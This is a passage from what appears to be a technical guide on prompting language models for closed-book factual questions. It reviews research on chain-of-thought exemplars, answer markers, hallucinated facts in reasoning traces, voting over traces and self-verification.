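Calderon and colleagues wrote multiple-choice versions of their Wikipedia questions, each with three wrong options of the same type and theme as the right one, and shuffled the options so that the right answer appeared equally often in each position. With these options, the models no longer had trouble with reversed questions. Trained reasoning had much the same effect for GPT-5. Answer options and a reasoning trace therefore partly substitute for each other on reversed questions, so a test that supplies one will understate the benefit of the other.

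That doesn't settle the matter in favour of exemplars. The large gains on open single-fact questions came mostly from trained reasoning in recent models, while Sprague and colleagues tested prompted reasoning in older ones. Some of the difference between a 1.7-point gain on MMLU and GPT-OSS-20B's gain of 5 to 15 points on open trivia questions may therefore come from the models rather than the question format. In addition, MMLU asks about concepts as well as obscure names, and reasoning seems to help recall most with rare facts.

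A gain on a multiple-choice test also doesn't establish a gain on open questions, because it may come from eliminating options, which chat users don't supply. Raman and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to have the model reason about the question before it sees the options, then require it to answer with a single letter. Scores obtained this way tracked performance on open questions well. However, reasoning models can't easily be held to a single letter, and they can go back to eliminating options if they reason again after seeing them.

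A tester who has only multiple-choice questions can also delete the options and grade the replies with a model. Some questions don't work without their options, because they ask "which of the following" or end mid-sentence. When Raman and colleagues filtered out such questions from a collection that included ARC, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, about 63% remained. Running the four prompts on the remaining questions, with and without the options, would show how much of any gain depends on seeing the options.

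## Choosing and writing the exemplars

Sprague and colleagues found that exemplars with worked reasoning added little to a one-line instruction on multiple-choice tests, so the first decision in writing a closed-book prompt is whether to include exemplars. The next decisions are how many to write, which questions to use, what the reasoning should contain and how to mark the answer. Most of the evidence on whether to include exemplars comes from recent models doing mathematics, while most of the evidence on the other decisions comes from 2021 to 2023 models.

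### Whether to use exemplars

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested instruction-tuned open models, including the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on school arithmetic and competition mathematics. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, so the study compares few-shot with zero-shot chain of thought. With eight exemplars, the stronger models scored about the same as with none, or lower, and using five published methods to choose the exemplars did not change this. Exemplars clearly helped only weak or older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B.

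Adding exemplars changed whether Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on 183 of 1,319 arithmetic questions, but the total number missed differed by only one. The model missed 91 questions under both prompts, 92 only without exemplars and 91 only with them.

One explanation is that the usual exemplars, which people wrote for the models of 2022, are too simple for newer ones. So Cheng and colleagues tried solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These did better than the usual exemplars but rarely better than no exemplars. Replacing half of the exemplars' tokens with "XXX" made little difference in most settings, which suggests that the models mostly made little use of the exemplars.

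In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), which also used school arithmetic, exemplars lowered scores. Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored at most 74.1% with reasoning exemplars from the dataset and 83.8% without any. A Qwen model scored at most 83.4% with them and 88.6% without.

Accuracy seems to fall more for reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five of them exemplars that were long DeepSeek-R1 solutions to similar problems. The baseline was the models' usual reasoning without exemplars. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one exemplar lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%.

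The models tended to copy steps from the exemplar or to miss what was different about the new problem. In one case, the exemplar ruled out certain adjacent pairs, while the real question ruled out three occupied chairs in a row. The model wrongly ruled out any two neighbouring chairs. Letting the model reason with the exemplar in view, then removing the exemplar before it answered, recovered some but not all of the loss. The equivalent mistake on a factual question would be to copy a name from the exemplar, though the study did not test recall.

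Developers have given similar advice. Wang, Liang and colleagues report that DeepSeek warned that standard few-shot chain-of-thought prompts may hurt its reasoning models' performance, and evaluated those models without exemplars. They also report that OpenAI recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts in its guide to its o-series reasoning models. Neither recommendation is specific to factual questions, and both date from September 2025 or earlier, so the current documentation is worth checking for newer models.

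A search of preprints found no test from 2025 or 2026 that compared reasoning exemplars with plain ones on closed-book questions with free answers. The 2026 closed-book studies by Gekhman and colleagues, Yang, Zang and colleagues, and Ma and Hewitt rely on trained reasoning or an instruction. *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (2025) compares a new method that needs no exemplars with a prompt containing five exemplars made of sub-questions. The two performed about equally well on MMLU and StrategyQA.

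The closest test uses multiple-choice questions. In *MHQA*, Racha, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a set of 2,475 expert-checked questions on mental health, including 324 "factoid" questions that test a fact directly. They wrote three exemplars that compare the options one by one before concluding. The baseline prompt had no exemplars and asked for an option with a brief justification.

| Accuracy (%), no exemplars → three exemplars | All questions | Factoid questions |
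|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.7 → 50.3 | 61.8 → 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 → 66.0 | 58.3 → 57.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.9 → 71.2 | 64.5 → 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 → 78.6 | 74.0 → 72.2 |

Three of the four models barely changed. On the factoid questions, GPT-3.5 answered about ten more correctly and GPT-4o about six fewer, and either change could be chance. Llama 3's loss is far too large to be chance, but its successor of the same size improved overall, so the most likely cause is that the scoring could not read some of its replies. The study did not test exemplars without reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the exemplars themselves.

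For an instruction-tuned model, it makes sense to start with an instruction to reason and no exemplars, then add exemplars only if they raise the score on held-out questions. A base model, however, needs exemplars to learn that an answer should come next.

### How many

Few experiments vary the number of reasoning exemplars on factual questions. Yao and colleagues noted that writing more than six for HotpotQA or three for FEVER did not improve performance, but those exemplars mixed reasoning with searches. The same is probably true of their closed-book exemplars, though they did not report testing it.

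*Bactrainus* (2025) has the most detailed comparison, on HotpotQA with the supporting text supplied, so the models did not have to recall anything. One exemplar without reasoning worked best, raising F1 from 74.5 to 77.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 80.0 to 82.7 for the 70B version. Further exemplars gave no steady gain. Reasoning lowered the 8B model's score at every number of exemplars. It helped the 70B model at two, four and eight exemplars, but the best of those scores was about half a point below the model's score with one exemplar without reasoning.

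GPT-3, a base model, kept improving on closed-book questions as Brown and colleagues added plain exemplars. Most closed-book experiments that found gains with reasoning exemplars used four to six. Four is a reasonable start, and one and eight are easy to try as well.

### Which questions

Exemplars that resemble the real question can help a great deal. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021), GPT-3 answered 100 closed-book items from Natural Questions with ten plain exemplars each. It got 46 right when the exemplars were the most similar questions in the training set and 31 when they were the least similar.

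Some of that gain may come from leakage, because some training and test questions in Natural Questions ask for the same fact, and a search for the most similar questions would find these duplicates. Similar exemplars also carry a risk when they include reasoning, which gives the model much more to copy than a bare answer does. The reasoning models in *From Harm to Help* copied steps from similar problems.

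The exemplars should at least be of the same kind as the real questions. When Wang, Sun and colleagues replaced their StrategyQA exemplars with arithmetic ones in the same format, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 61.4%. That was worse than the 65.9% it scored with StrategyQA exemplars that contained no reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, the same swap lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

It may also matter whether the model knows the answers in the exemplars. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (*Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, 2023) tested this closed-book on questions with several right answers, such as who has been president of the United States. They asked the model each question, then built sets of five plain exemplars from questions it had answered fully, half or not at all. They suspected that exemplars with unknown answers teach a model to make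 up plausible names, and that exemplars with only familiar answers don't encourage it to attempt harder questions.

The half-known exemplars had the highest exact-match scores for both Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 on all three question sets, but they never beat the next-best set by more than 0.4 points. The pattern was clearer when the questions stayed fixed and each exemplar showed only one of the right answers. Llama 2 was then more accurate if that answer was one it knew well.

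For reasoning exemplars, this suggests checking whether the model knows the intermediate facts as well as the answers. If an exemplar names the director of an obscure film and the model has never stored that fact, the model can learn from it only to state a director's name with confidence. This is an extrapolation, because Lee and colleagues did not test reasoning on factual questions.

### What the reasoning should contain

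*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the reasoning in an exemplar needs to be correct. It used exemplars with deliberately invalid reasoning for school arithmetic and for Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions. In one Bamboogle exemplar, the question is who Dambar Shah's grandchild was. The valid reasoning is that Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah, whose child was Rudra Shah. The invalid reasoning is that Dambar Shah was king of the Gorkha Kingdom, that Dravya Shah established the kingdom, and that Dravya Shah had a child named Rudra Shah. It reaches the right name without showing that Rudra Shah was Dambar Shah's grandchild. Two of the four Bamboogle exemplars also had wrong final answers.

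They damaged valid reasoning in two other ways. In one version, the steps came in the wrong order, so that a step relied on something not yet established. In the other, the reasoning was off topic, for example discussing the brother-in-law of a "Metis Amando" in answer to the question about Dambar Shah. The table gives Bamboogle scores for four models and arithmetic scores for the main one. Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

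| Reasoning in the exemplars | Bamboogle, text-davinci-002 (F1) | Bamboogle, text-davinci-003 (F1) | Bamboogle, PaLM (F1) | Bamboogle, Flan-PaLM (F1) | Arithmetic, text-davinci-002 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain exemplars) | 20.6 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 15.4 |
| Valid | 45.2 | 59.5 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 48.5 |
| Invalid | 39.4 | 56.4 | 46.1 | 52.8 | 39.5 |
| Steps out of order | 33.8 | 55.2 | 33.6 | 54.0 | 23.1 |
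| Off topic | 23.9 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 51.9 | 11.0 |

Wang, Min and colleagues report that invalid reasoning kept 80% to 90% of the performance of valid reasoning. That figure counts the whole score, including the part that plain exemplars already achieve. The share of the gain that survived is a better measure:

(invalid − plain) / (valid − plain) = (39.4 − 20.6) / (45.2 − 20.6) ≈ 76%

On arithmetic, the corresponding figure is 73%. On Bamboogle, it ranges from 63% for PaLM to 91% for text-davinci-003.

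text-davinci-002's lower score on Bamboogle with invalid reasoning may be partly luck. On 20 questions, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer. The prompt with valid reasoning did so on 14 of them and the prompt with invalid reasoning on 6, which gives a McNemar statistic of 8² / 20 = 3.2 and a *p*-value of about 0.07. On arithmetic, the split was 134 to 62, which chance can't explain.

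Even when the exemplars contained invalid reasoning, text-davinci-002's own steps were almost always sound if it reached the right answer. It also named the intermediate entity in Bamboogle questions about as often as with valid exemplars (44.4% against 45.2%). Wang, Min and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to reason during training, and that the exemplars mainly showed it what kind of text to write.

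This explains why relevance and order matter more than validity. The model copies visible features of the exemplars, and an invalid exemplar still starts from the names in the question and proceeds step by step towards an answer. An off-topic exemplar shows reasoning unrelated to its question. With such exemplars, the model wrote irrelevant reasoning in 15 of the 20 arithmetic replies that the team read, often about cats and dogs or bus passengers. When the exemplars' wording was out of order, it wrote disordered steps in 14 of 20. In a closed-book answer, disorder removes the main benefit of writing out the steps, because the intermediate fact has to be on the page before the model recalls the next one.

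On Bamboogle, the two models with more relevant training, text-davinci-003 and Flan-PaLM, lost less from every kind of damage to the exemplars than the other two. On arithmetic, Flan-PaLM's accuracy hardly changed, but off-topic reasoning cut text-davinci-003's accuracy from 54.5% to 16.2%. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), invalid exemplars barely changed the scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on arithmetic and logic. This fits Cheng and colleagues' later finding that strong models mostly ignore exemplars.

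This doesn't justify writing exemplars with only invalid reasoning, which lowered all four Bamboogle scores by 3 to 9 points. Invalid reasoning may be useful as a contrast to correct reasoning. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four exemplars, each with a correct explanation followed by one labelled as wrong. They made the wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the names and numbers in the correct ones.

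| Accuracy (%) | Plain exemplars | Reasoning | Right and wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (125 questions) | 12.0 | 40.8 | 56.8 |
| StrategyQA (500 questions) | 59.4 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The Bamboogle gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Chia and colleagues chose the shuffling method after comparing five kinds of error on Bamboogle and arithmetic. They did not use StrategyQA for that choice, and on it the contrast gave 52 more correct answers than ordinary reasoning alone, which is significant even in the worst case (52² / 390 ≈ 6.9, *p* below 0.01). The method takes very little effort to try, although this evidence comes from a 2023 model.

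Listing facts in a fixed format helped less. Wang, Sun and colleagues had their exemplars state each fact as a triple, such as (Derrick White, is a, basketball player), before the explanation. This raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on six question sets. Accuracy fell only slightly when some or even all of the triples were replaced with wrong ones.

### One good exemplar and two bad ones

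Suppose the exemplar question is "In which city was the composer of *The Magic Flute* born?" All three versions below end with the right answer.

| Version | Reasoning and answer |
|---|---|
| Good | Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart composed *The Magic Flute*. Mozart was born in Salzburg. So the final answer (the name of the city) is: Salzburg. |
| Bad, because it skips the intermediate fact | *The Magic Flute* is an opera that opened in Vienna in 1791. Its composer was born in Salzburg. So the final answer (the name of the city) is: Salzburg. |
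| Bad before single-fact questions | This question has two parts. The first part asks for a person, who is Mozart. The second part asks where that person was born, which is Salzburg. So the final answer (the name of the city) is: Salzburg. |

The second version looks like reasoning but never names Mozart. A model that follows it will write some background and then have to identify the composer and recall the birthplace in a single pass, though written reasoning is supposed to separate those steps. The second version also mentions a city that is not the answer.

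The third version is acceptable if all the real questions have two hops. Placed before a single-fact question, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it may lead the model to add an intermediate person the question doesn't need, because models copy the style of exemplars closely. Wang and colleagues, who studied PaLM, noticed that if every exemplar reasons in the form "The first... the second...", the model tends to do the same. For single-fact questions, an exemplar that recalls closely related facts, such as the winners in neighbouring years, is a better choice, given Gekhman and colleagues' findings on factual priming. If the test mixes both kinds of question, the exemplars should include both.

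### Reasoning written by people or by the model

Exemplars don't have to be hand-written. In the experiment mentioned in the section on fair tests, where reasoning written by PaLM often worked better than their own, Wang and colleagues took four steps:

1. They chose four to six exemplar questions for a task and wrote reasoning for each.
2. They left one question out, used the others as the prompt, and sampled 1,024 pieces of reasoning for the missing one.
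3. They kept only the samples that ended in the right answer.
4. They put one of these, chosen at random, in place of the hand-written reasoning for that question, then ran the whole test again.

They repeated this for every exemplar. The hand-written reasoning did significantly worse than no reasoning on three of the four tasks, which were judging whether one sentence follows from another, comparing word senses and classifying sentiment. The fourth, BoolQ, was the only question-answering task, so the experiment is weaker evidence about factual questions than about prompts in general.

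Human-written and PaLM-generated explanations can differ subtly. For the question about using an Oyster card at Epsom, the human wrote that Epsom station serves a town in Surrey and is outside the Oyster zone. One of PaLM's versions explained that the Oyster card is a prepaid card for London transport and that Epsom is in Surrey. Nobody could say in advance which would work better, and a writer who tries only one version can't know whether it is a poor one.

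Voting over many versions of the exemplars avoids having to choose one, but it is not the best use of the computation. On closed-book HotpotQA, voting over 40 prompts with different model-written reasoning scored 30.9%, and voting over different orders of the exemplars scored 30.3%. PaLM reached 33.8% by self-consistency with a single unchanged prompt. A practical approach is to have the model draft several versions, discard those with the wrong answer, check the rest for false facts, and test a few complete sets.

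### How to mark the answer

Every exemplar should end with the same phrase, followed by the answer in the format used for scoring. Wang, Min and colleagues included the type of answer in the phrase, as in "So the final answer (the name of the person) is:". They did not test whether the part in brackets helps, but it could prevent replies that give a country when the answer should be a city.

The answer marker can account for much of the apparent benefit of exemplars. In Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic tests, the prompt told models to put the answer in a box, but a widely used scoring program took the last number in each reply as the answer and often misread boxed answers. Exemplars appeared to help because they led models to end with a plain number. Once the team corrected the scoring, the prompt without exemplars did better.

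They confirmed this by blanking out parts of the exemplars while keeping the original scoring. Exemplars still raised the score when "xxx" replaced the questions and the reasoning and only "So the answer is..." remained, but not when that phrase was removed too. An instruction can have the same effect without exemplars, as in the prompt by Yang, Zang and colleagues that asks for a last line beginning "Final answer:".

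For questions with several right answers, the order of the answers in the exemplars also affects the reply. When Lee and colleagues listed them alphabetically, Llama 2's answers followed alphabetical order about 94% of the time, and it gave about 1.5 more answers per question than when the exemplar answers were in random order. Listing the answers from best known to least known often improved its scores.

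## False facts in the reasoning, and how to catch them

When the exemplars include intermediate facts, the model writes out intermediate facts too, and it may invent some of them. Researchers call these fluent false statements hallucinations. A hallucination early in a chain of thought can lead to a wrong answer even when the rest of the reasoning is sound.

### What went wrong in PaLM's traces

Yao, Zhao and colleagues read 100 of PaLM's closed-book chain-of-thought replies to HotpotQA questions, 50 that exact match had marked right and 50 that it had marked wrong. They attributed 56% of the replies marked wrong to invented facts or reasoning and 16% to faulty reasoning. The remaining 28% gave acceptable answers that did not match the label. Of the replies marked right, 14% also contained something invented.

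The percentages correspond to 28 replies and 7 replies, so the true shares could plausibly be from 42% to 69% and from 7% to 26%. Weighting them by PaLM's score of 29.4% gives a rough estimate that 44% of all its replies contained something invented. Exact match marked only about one in ten of those right. About 4% of all replies therefore reached a right answer through false material, which matters to anyone who shows the reasoning to readers.

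PaLM scored 28.7% with plain exemplars, so it would have missed most of the questions behind the 56% figure even without writing out its reasoning first. The figure therefore does not mean that reasoning spoiled those answers. In many of these cases, the trace probably shows gaps in the model's knowledge.

The same researchers also read replies from their own method, in which PaLM searched Wikipedia as it reasoned. None of its 50 sampled failures came from invented material. But the method scored slightly lower on HotpotQA (27.4%) because it made more reasoning errors, often by repeating itself, and 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

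### An audit of Gemini's traces

Gekhman and colleagues checked facts on a much larger scale, using traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, without exemplars. They sampled 100 traces per question and reused the lists of facts from their priming experiment, having already removed statements that gave away the answer. A model with web search then checked each fact separately. They dropped traces that stated no facts or contained facts the checker couldn't judge.

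| | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from traces with only true facts | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| Right answers from traces with a false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| Relative loss, all questions pooled | 36% | 55% |
| Slope of the within-question line | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Relative loss implied by the slope | 16% | 14% |

The first two rows exaggerate the effect of false facts, because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, whatever its trace contains. If 10 of 100 traces for the easy question contain a false fact, and 90 of 100 for the hard one, then the pooled accuracy is 82% for clean traces and 18% for traces with a false fact, a 64-point gap even though the false facts had no effect.

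So Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces containing a false fact and at least ten clean ones, and left out those that the model always or never got right. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers from traces with a false fact against the share from clean traces, and fitted a line. A slope of 1 through the origin would mean no difference. If the fitted lines pass near the origin, a slope of 0.84 means that a question with 50% right answers from clean traces has 42% from traces with a false fact. In that case, less than half of the relative gap remains on SimpleQA Verified, and about a quarter on EntityQuestions.

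Even the remaining gap may be too large. Ten traces give only a rough estimate of a success rate (a true 50% can come out as 20% or 80%). This noise in the clean-trace rates flattens a fitted line even when the two groups do equally well, so the average difference per question would be a better measure. The checker's instructions were also to call a fact false when it found no evidence either way, so some obscure true facts probably counted as false. The team confirmed the checker's accuracy by hand on only 20 facts.

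A false fact may push the model towards a wrong name, or the model may already favour the wrong name and state false facts that fit it. True facts in the prompt helped the model in the priming experiment, so false ones probably do some harm. Inserting false facts into otherwise good traces would test directly whether they do.

### Errors the model can recognise

A model sometimes states a false fact that it would reject if asked about it separately. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this in ChatGPT and GPT-4, prompted without exemplars, using 500 yes/no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a list of flights connects two cities, and whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college. Only the last kind tests closed-book knowledge of the world.

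GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave a yes or no as their first word more than 95% of the time, then justified it. When asked whether a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered yes and gave John P. Hale as the example. When asked in a new session where Hale had studied, it answered Bowdoin College. Across the three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them in a new session, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern snowballing, because the model commits to an early mistake and makes further mistakes to stay consistent with it.

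These percentages come only from questions about false claims, so a model that answers no to everything would score 100%. The experimenters would also need to ask about true claims to show that the models could tell the two apart.

Adding "Let's think step by step" moved the answer to the end and removed most of the errors. The table counts GPT-4's mistakes.

| Question set (500 each) | Answer first | Reasoning first | Remaining errors that GPT-4 recognised |
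|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 435 | 0 | None to check |
| Prime numbers | 374 | 37 | 35 |
| Flights | 442 | 21 | 20 |

GPT-4's perfect score on the senator questions is less impressive than it looks, because the correct answer to all of them is no. Reasoning may have made the model more careful, or just more inclined to say no. But errors also fell by a very large amount on the other two sets, and a greater tendency to say no can't explain the improvement on the prime-number questions, where the correct answer is always yes.

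Of the 58 errors that remained, 55 rested on a claim that GPT-4 rejected when asked about it separately. Reasoning first therefore keeps the model from committing to a hasty answer, but the model can still commit to a false step. The same should hold for worked exemplars, which also put the answer last. The 58 errors concerned divisors and flights in the prompt, so they don't show how often invented facts about the world snowball.

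### Reasoning can hide the signs of a mistake

Several automatic detectors look for hallucinations without consulting outside sources. Some use the probability the model assigned to its own words, some ask the model how sure it is, and some compare several sampled answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether these detectors still work when the model reasons before answering. They used three kinds of step-by-step prompt, all without exemplars, on four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

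On multiple-choice questions, AUROC measures how well the probability of the chosen option separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B on the hard part of ARC, AUROC fell from 86% with a direct prompt to 77% with "step by step" reasoning. The model became more accurate, but it also became nearly as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

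The team then ran eight detectors on three closed-book question sets and one summarisation set. Reasoning made the detectors worse in 440 of 768 settings (57%). If reasoning made no difference, about half would get worse by chance, so reasoning harms detection on average, but far from always. The settings also share models and questions, so they provide less evidence than 768 independent settings would.

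One TriviaQA question asks for Walter Matthau's first film. With reasoning, a model wrote that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, which it had not consulted, and gave a wrong answer. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The right answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 additional samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another, so comparing samples still gave some warning.

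Cheng, Su and colleagues' counts only partly support their conclusion that detectors based on comparing samples hold up best on answers with reasoning. EigenScore, which measures the spread among sampled answers, got worse in 48 of 96 settings, as expected by chance. SelfCheckGPT-NLI, which checks whether samples contradict the answer, got worse in 56, including 21 of the 24 on TriviaQA. These counts also don't show how much worse each detector became. It is safest to assume that any detector tuned on direct answers needs retesting on answers with reasoning.

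### False answers from reasoning models

Developers have reported conflicting results on whether training a model to reason, as distinct from prompting it with exemplars, makes it hallucinate more. OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1, while DeepSeek reported that its R1 model improved on SimpleQA. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the disagreement by comparing reasoning models with the models they were built from. They gave the base models three exemplars to fix the answer format, and gave the chat models the same three.

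The results depended on the training. Some developers fine-tune a model on long worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning, while others use only one of these stages. The table shows a selection.

| Training | Comparison | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
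| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Worked solutions only | Llama 3.1 8B → version distilled from R1 | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Worked solutions only | Llama 3.3 70B → version distilled from R1 | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

The Qwen3-32B row gives the cleanest comparison because it compares one model with itself. In the other rows, the two models differ in everything that the extra training changed. The losses under reinforcement learning alone don't contradict the gains that Yang, Zang and colleagues got by using it to reward right answers to factual questions.

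But these scores measure accuracy, which can fall without a rise in false answers. One of the models trained only with reinforcement learning was asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about fear. It repeated the same invented line until it ran out of room and never gave an answer. That counts as an error, but it wouldn't leave a reader believing something false. Such loops appeared in 15% to 18% of that model's wrong replies, compared with about 6% for a model trained in both stages.

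Yao, Liu and colleagues also describe replies in which the final answer contradicts the reasoning. In their example, the reasoning names Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, but the final answer is Fred Hager. They list Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so reference answers need checking too.

Counting refusals separately, as in a fair test, shows whether a model is more accurate or only more willing to guess. Which of two models is better then depends on what a false answer costs. Suppose that these are their results on 100 questions:

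| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Bold model | 50 | 45 | 5 | 53% |

The bold model gives 10 more right answers than the cautious one and 25 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 0.4 times (10/25) as much harm as a right answer does good. The same calculation works for two prompts. If a reasoning prompt gives 20 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones than a direct prompt, it is worth using only if a wrong answer does less than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

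*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with prompts about things that do not exist, where the right response is to decline. It found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others. The reasoning models were more likely to decline when the prompt asked whether the thing existed, but did much worse on other kinds of prompt. More reasoning did not increase hallucination, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. This seems to conflict with the SimpleQA results of Zhao and colleagues, in which the same model gave many more wrong answers at high effort. Part of the explanation may be that GPT-OSS-20B often ran past the token limit on *PhantomBench* at higher effort, and an unfinished reply contains no false answer.

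The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but treats the question as unsettled for models trained in both stages. None of this evidence concerns reasoning exemplars, though they could have a similar effect if they all end in confident answers, since the model copies their form. An obvious remedy to try is to add an exemplar that ends in "I don't know" and count the refusals separately.

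### Voting over traces

Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer across several reasoning traces, is the simplest remedy because it needs no checker. If invented facts vary from one trace to the next while true ones recur, the most common answer is more likely to be right than any single one. Wang and colleagues raised PaLM's exact-match score on HotpotQA from 28.9% to 33.8% by voting over 40 traces, and Yao, Zhao and colleagues used 21. In the table, the first column of gains compares one answer with reasoning exemplars to one without, and the second shows what voting adds.

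| Test | Model | Reasoning, one answer (points) | Vote over traces, further gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Wang and colleagues) | PaLM | +1.8 | +4.9 |
| HotpotQA (Yao, Zhao and colleagues) | PaLM | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| BoolQ | PaLM | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| OpenBookQA | PaLM | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| ARC, hard | PaLM | −1.9 | +3.5 |
| FEVER | PaLM | −0.8 | +4.1 |
| BoolQ | code-davinci-002 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
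| OpenBookQA | code-davinci-002 | −1.0 | +8.0 |
| ARC, hard | code-davinci-002 | −2.3 | +3.9 |

Voting added more than the reasoning did in every row, and it turned four small losses into gains. The 4.9-point gain on HotpotQA is 49 questions out of 1,000, which is borderline significant even in the worst case (49² / 627 ≈ 3.8, *p* about 0.05). The consistency across tests is more convincing than any single row.

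A paper that reports only the voted score therefore overstates how much worked examples help someone who asks once. Voting also takes 21 or 40 times as much computation. Neither team ran the obvious control, a vote over direct answers. Yang, Zang and colleagues ran one on small models and found that voting over 32 direct answers gained little, and that using 8, 16 or 64 made no meaningful difference.

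Voting works differently with reasoning because a model can reach the same answer by many routes. The total probability of an answer is

P(answer) = sum over all traces of P(trace) × P(answer given that trace)

Suppose the most likely reasoning route, with a probability of 30%, leads to a wrong name, and three others, with 25%, 25% and 20%, all lead to the right one. Greedy decoding will tend to follow the most likely route and get the question wrong. Voting adds up the other three and gets it right. A direct answer has no routes to add up. So the extra 4.9 points on HotpotQA come from combining reasoning with voting, not from the exemplars or voting alone.

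Majority voting can't fix a false fact that the model states consistently. If 40% of the traces end at the right name and 60% at the same wrong one, a vote over 21 traces is right only about 17% of the time, compared with 40% for a single trace.

The size of the majority also helps indicate whether an answer is reliable. When fewer than half of PaLM's traces agreed on an answer, Yao, Zhao and colleagues had the model search Wikipedia instead. This raised its score from 33.4% to 34.2% on HotpotQA and from 60.4% to 64.6% on FEVER. A closed-book system can't search, but it could decline to answer when fewer than half of its traces agree.

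Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy. Yao, Liu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and compared the share giving the most common answer with how often that answer was right. The average gap was 12 points for a model trained in both stages and 18 points for Qwen3-14B, which was trained only on worked solutions. Anyone setting an agreement cut-off should choose it on held-out questions for the model in use.

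### Choosing traces by their facts

One can keep only the traces whose facts pass a check, instead of counting answers. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this with their existing 100 traces for each question. They calculated how often a random trace would lead to a right answer when drawn from all the traces, from those that stated any facts, and from those whose facts had all passed the check.

| Traces to draw from | SimpleQA Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
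|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that state facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those that state only true facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

The full gains in the last row are 3.4 points on SimpleQA Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions, but the checker used web search, so this is not a closed-book result. A system that can search for every intermediate fact could also search for the answer. The filter in the middle row only checks whether a trace contains a concrete statement, which requires no search, and it accounts for 2.3 of the 3.4 points and 1.5 of the 2.9. It takes little effort to apply, and testers can use it on traces from exemplars as well.

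The simulation left out the few questions with no qualifying trace. A real system would need a fallback for those, and would have to keep sampling until a suitable trace appeared. The team also did not combine the filter with voting, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if voting were already in use.

### Checking facts in separate prompts

If a model often rejects its own false claims in a new session, it can serve as its own checker. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method on this idea. It has four steps:

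1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of its answers.

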